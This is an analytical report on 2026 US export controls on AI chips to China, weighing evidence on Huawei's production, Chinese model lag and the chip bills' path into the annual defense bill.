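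Foreign toolmakers might also replace their American parts to escape US control. ASML could buy more light sources from Gigaphoton, a Japanese supplier, and fewer from its own factory in San Diego. That alone would not exempt its machines, because the bill covers foreign equipment with any controlled American content, and even equipment containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Removing all of that from a lithography machine would take many years, and the House version of the law would expire after five. The greater risk for American suppliers is that foreign toolmakers choose non-American parts for their next generation of machines because they expect Washington to use the same power again.

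## Would tighter controls slow China's AI?

Tighter controls would probably slow Chinese AI companies, but the available evidence isn't enough to tell by how much. There is strong evidence that existing controls have held back China's chip production. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, largely because controls limit its access to advanced manufacturing and memory. The evidence of an effect on AI models is much weaker. The best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by roughly three to seven months on most measures, and limited access to chips is only one possible cause.

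### The case for tighter controls

McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that computing power is the only ingredient of AI in which the United States has a significant advantage. He worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council before joining the Council on Foreign Relations. He thinks China matches or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The computing power needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country that can't keep adding chips falls behind even if its engineers are just as good.

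Supporters also believe that a short lead has military value, and cybersecurity is one example. Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, a Chinese "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backward from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If American companies have comparable tools six months earlier, they can use that time to find and repair flaws before anyone can download such a model. Nvidia says the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). That is only partly reassuring, because an army can use a model that a civilian company trained.

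FDD Action argues for writing controls into law because China can treat every summit as a chance to undo rules that rest on executive action alone, whereas a statute sets a minimum that negotiators can't trade away. Recent history fits this argument, since the Trump administration approved sales of the H20 and then the H200 in return for a share of the proceeds. The White House rejects the charge of weakness and says it runs "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares a deal-making approach to China with strict enforcement and describes something in between as more likely than either.

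### The case against them

Opponents believe the controls are strengthening the competitor they were meant to hold back. Chinese companies need AI chips, and if they can't buy them from Nvidia they buy them from Huawei, which spends the money on better chips. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, by the industry research firm Futurum Group. That is almost 14-fold growth in nine quarters, faster than Nvidia grew from the same starting level. Futurum expects China to stop depending on foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Nvidia's Jensen Huang put China even closer in 2025, calling it "nanoseconds behind", according to Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us*.

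The same logic applies to software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA platform, and years of habit and accumulated code keep them using it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can catch up this decade, but says CANN could improve as developers short of Nvidia chips move their work to Huawei's and report faults to its engineers. CUDA improved in much the same way, through pressure from demanding customers. Opponents fear that developers elsewhere will then adopt Chinese models tuned for Chinese chips, and that American companies will lose those developers permanently.

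Opponents also say that tighter controls would reduce the revenue that pays for research in the United States, and they worry that buyers would trust American technology less. In September 2026 a coalition led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, told congressional leaders that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would discourage buyers.

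Some analysts who favor controls expect only modest results. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

### How far behind are Chinese chips?

Supporters most often quote a comparison from McGuire's December 2025 article. He calculated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones, and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He compared the chips' total processing performance, taking figures for future chips from the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. He had already disputed Huang's "nanoseconds" remark in ChinaTalk's interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

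Epoch AI's later study of Huawei found a gap of nearly seven times in 2026, rising to about 17.5 times in 2027. The 2026 figure is higher than McGuire's mainly because Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has less rated processing power than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei made the 950's two processor dies much smaller, probably because SMIC, which makes them, produces a smaller share of defective dies when the dies are small. The 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

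The close match between 17 and 17.5 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both figures depend on the companies' plans, which have since changed. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra systems have slipped to 2028, and it notes that Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September 2026. The gap may therefore take longer than expected to reach 17 times. A single product's delay has less effect on Epoch AI's broader finding that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

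Comparing chips on arithmetic alone understates how competitive Huawei is for some uses. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with the fastest memory and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but both provide the same memory speed per dollar. Running a finished model often depends on memory speed, so Huawei is more competitive there than in training.

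Other comparisons overstate Huawei's performance. Its 910C chip is close to Nvidia's H100 on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only about 60 percent as well, McGuire writes. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, with 384 in a current system and 8,192 in one due at the end of 2026, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. In the largest Huawei system, data traveling between distant chips has to share crowded links, and Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this slows the system.

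### How many chips can China make?

McGuire gave two scenarios for Huawei's production, one at the top of the published estimates and one he considered very aggressive. The table compares them with Epoch AI's later estimates.

| | McGuire, main scenario | McGuire, aggressive scenario | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei AI chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
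| Nvidia AI chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | Under 3 percent | About 4 percent | Under 4 percent |

If Epoch AI is right, Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as McGuire projected in his main scenario and four times as many as the Commerce Department forecast that June. This is a good reason to distrust low forecasts of Chinese output. But McGuire's conclusion still holds, because Huawei was far behind even in his aggressive scenario. Epoch AI estimates 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

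High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle. Before the United States restricted exports of it in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. It breaks down the year's 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

| Memory | Huawei chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory | 750,000 |
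| Stockpiled foreign memory, or memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

US restrictions on high-bandwidth memory left Huawei short of it, so half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower substitute. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

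China's memory makers are expanding quickly, though. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is no more than 18 percent of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. China doesn't have to match Nvidia to train very capable models, so Chinese developers can gain a lot of capability even if Huawei's production stays far below Nvidia's.

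For now, the shortage is visible in China's data centers. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in the country. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

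Chinese companies have filled part of the gap by renting computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* report, puts the foreign computing power they use remotely at the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 forecast dates from October, before the US government restricted such rentals. The 2026 figure slightly exceeds Huawei's entire production for the year, so a strict limit on remote access could, in the short term, take more computing power from Chinese developers than Huawei can add.

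### How far behind are Chinese models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first public closed model to reach it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model.

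Other measures give longer gaps. Most of them compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. This is a reasonable substitute because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3.

| Comparison | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
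| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same study | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The two cybersecurity estimates come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They use different tests and models, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap widened after July. In AISI's own series, the gap was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

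The difference between public and private tests matters more. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, because the questions end up in training data. The private results therefore probably better reflect how the models handle unfamiliar work, and they suggest that the gap is longer than three months. All of these comparisons leave out models that American companies haven't released.

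Still, the shrinking gap at release favors the opponents of controls. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek's R1 arrived 130 days behind the frontier, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no earlier open-weight model had scored as well relative to the frontier. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October, it scored 55 on a related index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and cost half as much to use.

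### Why a small gap fits both accounts

Even on the private tests, the gap between Chinese and American models is smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing power as China since 2022. If computing power alone determined how good a model is, and developers in both countries put the same share of it into their largest training runs, Chinese models would be about 16 months behind. This rough estimate assumes that training needs grow 4.2-fold a year.

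Opponents of controls can point to Chinese engineering. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), match models three or four times its size. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to several changes in how it builds and trains models. If scarcity drives this kind of work, tighter controls might produce more of it. But American companies can use the same methods once they are public, and can gain more from them because they have more chips.

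Supporters can answer that Chinese companies stayed close to their American rivals because the controls leaked. The companies bought weakened Nvidia chips legally, smuggled better ones, rented others abroad and distilled American models. If these channels kept the gap small, closing them would widen it. CSIS takes a similar view of DeepSeek, attributing its success partly to failures in the early controls.

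Test scores also don't measure how much a country can use its models. A country with few chips can concentrate them on training one excellent model and then struggle to serve it to hundreds of millions of people, or to run thousands of copies at once on a research problem. Chinese developers could be three months behind in quality and much further behind in how much work their models do. Supporters of tighter controls who care about military or economic power have reason to worry more about the second gap.

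### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese developers describe chips as a serious constraint. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's AI models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less (Huang and Qu, "Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips," *The Wall Street Journal*, 2026). McGuire notes that DeepSeek named computing power as a limit in the technical paper for its V3.2 model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

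The most specific forecast concerns Moonshot, which usually releases a major model about every six months. The company expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses access to overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Raschka's method can be used to roughly estimate the effect of such a delay. Suppose Moonshot were the only company releasing leading open models, and each arrived two months behind the frontier. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from two months to eight before the next model reset it, averaging five. With a release every twelve months, it would grow to fourteen, averaging eight. Other Chinese companies would release some models in between, but a developer short of chips would also struggle to keep its own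 releases only two months behind.

The forecast assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas access, which may never happen. The November rule requires licenses for large data centers but not for smaller rentals. The sources are anonymous, and the delay they expected hadn't happened yet. A company in Moonshot's position might also exaggerate the harm to win help from Beijing, or play it down to reassure investors.

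Z.AI is already behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defenses against distillation, and said the new chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same two pressures across the industry.

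That makes it hard to blame or credit chips alone. 佘 (2026) writes in a Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, that Chinese companies released no flagship model between late July and October 24, when K3.1 Pro appeared. The lull followed the American crackdown on distillation, and many people took it as proof that Chinese models had depended on copying. 佘 treats K3.1 Pro as a counterexample because Moonshot improved its model after the crackdown began. But Moonshot may have collected its training data earlier, so this one model can't settle whether Chinese models depended on copying.

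### What are sales to China worth to Nvidia?

Before the 2022 controls, Nvidia got 20 to 25 percent of its revenue from China, according to McGuire. Nvidia then sold weaker chips there, and China and Hong Kong still brought in about $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. That was 13 percent of its revenue, a smaller share than before because sales elsewhere had grown much faster.

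Reopening the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200 chip has made little difference. The US government granted licenses in May 2026, but Nvidia said they hadn't generated much interest, and sales of the chip in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the second quarter, Roll Call reported. Less advanced products still earned the company $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter.

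The argument that export controls reduce funding for American research has so far been weak for Nvidia. The company has had more orders than it can fill, so when it can't sell a chip to China, it can usually sell it to another customer. The argument would be much stronger if demand for AI chips fell and left Nvidia with unsold chips. It is already stronger for American makers of chipmaking equipment, which get about a third of their revenue from China.

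The H200's poor sales fit neither side's predictions. McGuire had warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028, but sales were far below that number. Opponents had expected legal sales to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, which didn't happen either. The Chinese government's policy is probably part of the reason. It had earlier blocked imports of the H20, which McGuire considers a tactic to win approval for better chips. If Beijing is willing to keep Nvidia out, Huawei will have a protected market whatever Congress does.

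### How strong is the evidence on cause?

Controls have clearly limited Chinese chip production. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, and its best process fits only about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. The memory shortage limits production further. Without the controls, Huawei could order its processors from TSMC, as Nvidia does.

It is harder to show that the controls caused Huawei's rise. They increased demand for its chips, and Epoch AI's account of how CANN could improve is plausible. But Huawei released CANN in 2018, four years before the US restricted AI chip sales to all of China, so it was already building an alternative to Nvidia. The controls probably sped up Huawei's sales growth and software development but slowed its hardware development. Futurum's revenue figures can't show which effect is larger, because they don't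 indicate what Huawei would have earned competing with Nvidia or what it could have built with better factories.

The evidence is weakest on the question that matters most to Congress, whether controls slow the progress of Chinese AI models. Developers' complaints, failed training runs and the Moonshot forecast all suggest that more chips would help. But this evidence isn't enough to tell how many months the controls have added to the gap, because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. The effect of the latest restrictions is even harder to isolate, because the November rule came while American companies were also blocking distillation.

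### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Some developments in 2027 and 2028 should favor one side over the other:

| What to watch | If supporters are right | If opponents are right |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Chinese and American models | Widens as rented and smuggled chips become scarce | Stays small or shrinks |
| Huawei's production after its foreign memory runs out | Stays close to what Chinese memory makers can supply | Grows much faster than Epoch AI expects |
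| Chips that Chinese developers choose when both are legal and available | Mostly Nvidia | Increasingly Huawei |
| Large data centers outside China | Few use Huawei chips | Many begin to |

The first row would be the easiest to misread, because the crackdown on distillation could also widen the gap. Comparing Chinese companies would help separate the two causes. The crackdown affects any developer that trains on American models' answers, while the November rule mainly affects those that rent large numbers of chips abroad. If Moonshot's releases slow down after the rule's licensing deadline in February 2027, while rivals with plenty of chips inside China keep their pace, lost computing power is the more likely cause. If they all slow down together, the distillation crackdown becomes a stronger explanation.

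Researchers should use private tests for the comparison, and should measure price, waiting times and usage limits as well as quality. A company short of chips might ration service to customers to save chips for its next flagship model, and that would not show up in a ranking of models.

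## How did the bills move from committee toward the annual defense bill?

The three main bills entered the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July 2026. By December 3, leaders of both chambers and the last committee chair whose consent they needed had agreed to include the bills in the final version. None was law at that point, and the leaders had not released the final text. A related measure had come almost as far in 2025 before negotiators removed it.

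### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act (short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have required any company seeking a license to sell advanced AI chips to China, or to another country under a US arms embargo, to certify that American customers had the first chance to buy the chips and that it had no backlog of American orders. Jim Banks, who now sponsors the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate, wrote the bill with Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate included it in the defense bill it passed in October 2025.

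Before selling the hundred servers to Shanghai, for example, the manufacturer would have had to offer them to American customers. This rule is close to a ban while demand exceeds supply, because some American company will nearly always want the chips, but it would restrict very little if demand fell. Nvidia argued that the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist, because the company didn't put foreign customers ahead of American ones.

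Faisal reports that Nvidia lobbied to remove the measure and that the White House backed the effort. Negotiators left it out of the final text they released on December 7, 2025, although the Senate had voted for it earlier. No member had to vote against it in public. Trump announced the H200 decision on December 8.

BIS's January rule and Brian Mast's June text for the AI Overwatch Act both keep part of the idea in weaker form. The rule makes H200 exporters certify that a sale won't delay American orders, and Mast's text would make BIS certify that American buyers won't face a shortage, but neither gives an American company the right to take the chips.

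### June and July in the House

Supporters first tried to add the bills to the House defense bill. In June, Mast, Bill Huizenga and Michael Baumgartner each offered one of the three main bills as an amendment. Huizenga's text for the Chip Security Act would also require the Defense Secretary to report every year on how China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's missiles, uses AI and exploits access to American and allied chips.

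Members submit their amendments to the House Rules Committee, which decides which ones the full House may debate. E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* reports that the committee allowed more than 300 amendments and blocked hundreds of others. It is unconfirmed whether Huizenga's amendment was among those allowed, so the House's later vote on the defense bill is evidence that it approved the Chip Security Act only if the bill it passed contains the act's text.

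The MATCH Act probably didn't reach the House floor. Most of the House Rules Committee's July list is alphabetical by sponsor, and the only amendment under Baumgartner's name would add $5 million for research on explosive materials.

The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by a vote of 216–212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The bill also contains the SAVE America Act, a Republican measure on voter eligibility (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). That measure is one likely reason the vote was so close. A defense bill usually needs some Democratic votes in the Senate, so the House text was unlikely to become law unchanged.

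The House bill does include one measure on Chinese chips, but it restricts purchases rather than exports. The measure, from Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, would stop the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese semiconductors made from silicon carbide, a material used mostly in power electronics.

### The Senate version and Beijing's response

News came on July 14, eight days before the House vote, that the Senate would add all three bills to its version of the defense bill. Chow describes the bills as an effort by Congress to tighten restrictions while the Trump administration was loosening some, including those on the H200.

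The Senate version included the chip bills, but the full Senate had apparently not yet passed it by mid-October. At that time, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the House had passed with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The chip bills also fall under the Senate Banking Committee's jurisdiction, and its chair, Tim Scott, had not publicly supported them.

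The Chinese embassy in Washington responded within two days of the July reports. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, acknowledged that the defense bill was a domestic American matter but said Beijing rejected "inserting negative content about China" into it. Liu argued that markets and companies' choices had created global supply chains, and that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to them served nobody.

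The statement Chow quotes contains no threat of specific retaliation. Its emphasis on supply chains fits the MATCH Act best. China has discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips, so a ban on Blackwell sales would partly match its own policy. But its chip factories still need foreign machines and repairs.

### Lobbying by Nvidia and AMD

Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his legislation, by which he seems to have meant mainly the GAIN AI Act. The $5 million figure comes from Banks himself.

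AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, has much the same commercial interest. It applied for licenses to sell its MI325X chip, which is roughly comparable to the H200, to Chinese companies. Less is publicly known about what AMD did about the bills. Both companies belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, which led the coalition that sent congressional leaders a letter in September warning about the effect of tighter controls on foreign buyers. The letter shows the industry's position but not how hard AMD itself lobbied.

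The campaign continued into November. Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, published his call for a "clean" defense bill on November 17, when political support was already shifting away from his position.

### The Megaspeed scandal

In November, allegations emerged that Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation over Nvidia chips. He stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive but was back in the job by December 3. He later testified that the relationship lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, CBS News reports. By those dates, it was still going on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

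Alice Huang is also accused of having ties to Chinese intelligence, though Jensen Huang said he had never had any indication of this. The scandal could affect the bills even if that accusation and the suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips are both false. Nvidia had long asked lawmakers to trust its account of where its chips went, and its chief executive turned out to have had a personal tie to one of the customers lawmakers were most worried about.

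Lawmakers soon turned to the Commerce Department too. House Democrats asked for records of a chip investigation in Singapore, and lawmakers examined whether officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). All three bills would give the department new duties. Doubts about the department are a reason to write firm limits into law, but they also make it less certain that the department would enforce those limits well.

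The House Foreign Affairs Committee added to the pressure on November 19 by publishing figures on licenses for the H200 and MI325X. According to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips, and by May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications.

| Buyer | Chips approved |
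|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Other companies with Chinese ties | About 608,000 |

The Defense Department has identified ties between all four named companies and the Chinese military. Together, the four account for almost a third of the approved chips. Under Mast's June text, BIS would have had to certify that each buyer had never supported China's military, even indirectly. It is hard to see how BIS could have certified that for these four.

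If the companies had bought every approved chip, they would have gained roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. But Nvidia said that it had made only "limited shipments", all of them legal, and had since stopped despite having licenses for more.

BIS responded that the figures showed its "long track record of transparency with Congress". That is a fair point about sharing information, since the committee needed the figures to publish them. The AI Overwatch Act's 30-day notice would add a chance to act on that information. Nvidia said the existing licensing process had taken more than half a year, so another 30 days would have lengthened it by about a sixth at most, which weakens the objection that such a review would cause serious delay.

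The scandal plausibly helps explain why nobody managed to remove the bills from the defense bill. It can't explain how they got in, because the Senate's plan to add them was already four months old. When Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act in 2025, it had a respected chief executive and a supportive White House. In November 2026, its chief executive had just resigned and the administration was divided.

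### The White House's position

The administration never gave the three bills clear public support, but its resistance became less visible over the year:

| When | Position |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Backed the removal of the GAIN AI Act |
| January 2026 | Gave technical advice on the AI Overwatch Act, while its AI adviser, David Sacks, endorsed criticism of the bill |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access by regulation; the Treasury Secretary said older chips needed no further limits |
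| December 3, 2026 | Had taken no public position on adding the three bills to the defense bill |

The November regulation gave the administration an alternative to new legislation. The administration announced the rule shortly before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping. Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the rule left Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers needed more safeguards. Many of the bills' supporters want to limit that discretion.

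Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against adding restrictions. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC on November 20, adding that the administration had curtailed remote access. His remark concerned older Nvidia chips such as the H200. It conflicts with the AI Overwatch Act's plan for Congress to review those sales, but not with a ban on Blackwell chips.

However, Bessent was not a strong advocate for leaving the matter to the Commerce Department. PBS News also reported that he had accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia chips out of China.

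The White House's silence in December could mean that Trump accepted the bills, that his advisers disagreed, or that they were still trying to change the text in private, but it is weak evidence for any of these. It did leave Republican leaders freer to include the bills in the defense bill than they had been to include the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

### The hearing of December 3

Scott gave his consent shortly before he opened the Senate Banking Committee's hearing with Huang. It was the first time he had signaled support for the bills, according to a Politico report quoted by Political Wire. Huang's answers at the hearing therefore can't have prompted his consent, though the revelations of the previous weeks may have.

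Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add them to the annual defense bill. Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee most able to block the bills, backed all three, so both parties' leaders on that committee supported them.

Banks questioned Huang about Nvidia's change of position. He described the company's lobbying against his bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. It is unclear from the reported exchange which comment Huang meant or whether he supported every part of the package.

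Nvidia had less to lose by supporting the bills in December 2026 than it would have had a year earlier. It no longer expected revenue from China, and its new tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds might satisfy part of the Chip Security Act. Fighting the bills during an investigation would also have been risky. This doesn't prove that Nvidia's support was insincere, but lawmakers have reason to check whether its lobbyists were asking for the same thing as its chief executive.

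Huang still favored selling to China. Scott said afterward that Huang had argued for serving Chinese companies so that they would build on Nvidia's technology, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

Senators also pressed the administration. Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall." CBS News reports that the committee then authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on December 17. Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican who proposed the subpoena, said Lutnick's reluctance had already led to two more Senate holds delaying nominations for Commerce Department posts. Lutnick wrote the same day that he would attend, but Congress may vote on the defense bill before he appears.

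### What is law and what is only reported

The reports of early December mix existing rules, political agreements and provisions that nobody outside the negotiations could yet read. Their status differs:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| BIS's January rule on the H200 and November rule on remote access | In force as regulations |
| AI Overwatch Act, Chip Security Act and MATCH Act | Leaders and committee chairs reportedly agreed to add them to the defense bill; not law |
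| An 18-month ban on Blackwells, 150 days for allies, and licenses for servicing | Reported terms of the agreement; final wording not public |
| House defense bill | Passed the House; not the final version |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Senate version passed the Senate in May; not law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January; not law |

The agreement is well supported, because Politico's account of Scott's endorsement fits Faisal's, which draws partly on Bloomberg. The detailed terms are less well supported, because they come mainly from Faisal's article, and a short news summary can easily omit an exception or a waiver. The House Armed Services Committee's web page of documents on the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists the House's own texts but no compromise version. One could exist elsewhere, but no final text, vote or signature had turned up.

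The reports also cover only the three main bills, so it's unclear whether negotiators added any of the other measures the House committee approved in April, such as the higher fines or the longer deadline for bringing cases. Congress could therefore give BIS three large new jobs without passing the smaller bills meant to help it do them.

### The remaining steps

Leaders expected to release the defense bill within days of Scott's endorsement. The votes and the president's signature can then follow quickly. In 2025, leaders released the text on December 7, the House passed it on December 10 and the Senate on December 17, and Trump signed it the next day.

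On December 7, 2026, Scott told Fox News that he was confident the three bills could pass that month. That plan could still change late, as happened with the GAIN AI Act. Until the leaders publish the text, they can drop or weaken a bill without a public vote. After that, removing one would be harder because both chambers would have to agree.

A dispute over another provision could also delay the whole package. For instance, if House Republicans insisted on keeping the SAVE America Act in the defense bill, Senate Democrats who support the chip bills might still vote against the package.

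Trump could also veto the annual defense bill, as he did in December 2020 over unrelated provisions. Congress overrode that veto on January 1, 2021. If Congress sent him this bill on December 18, 2026, he would have until December 30 to act. A veto that day would leave both chambers four days to override it before the current Congress ends on January 3.
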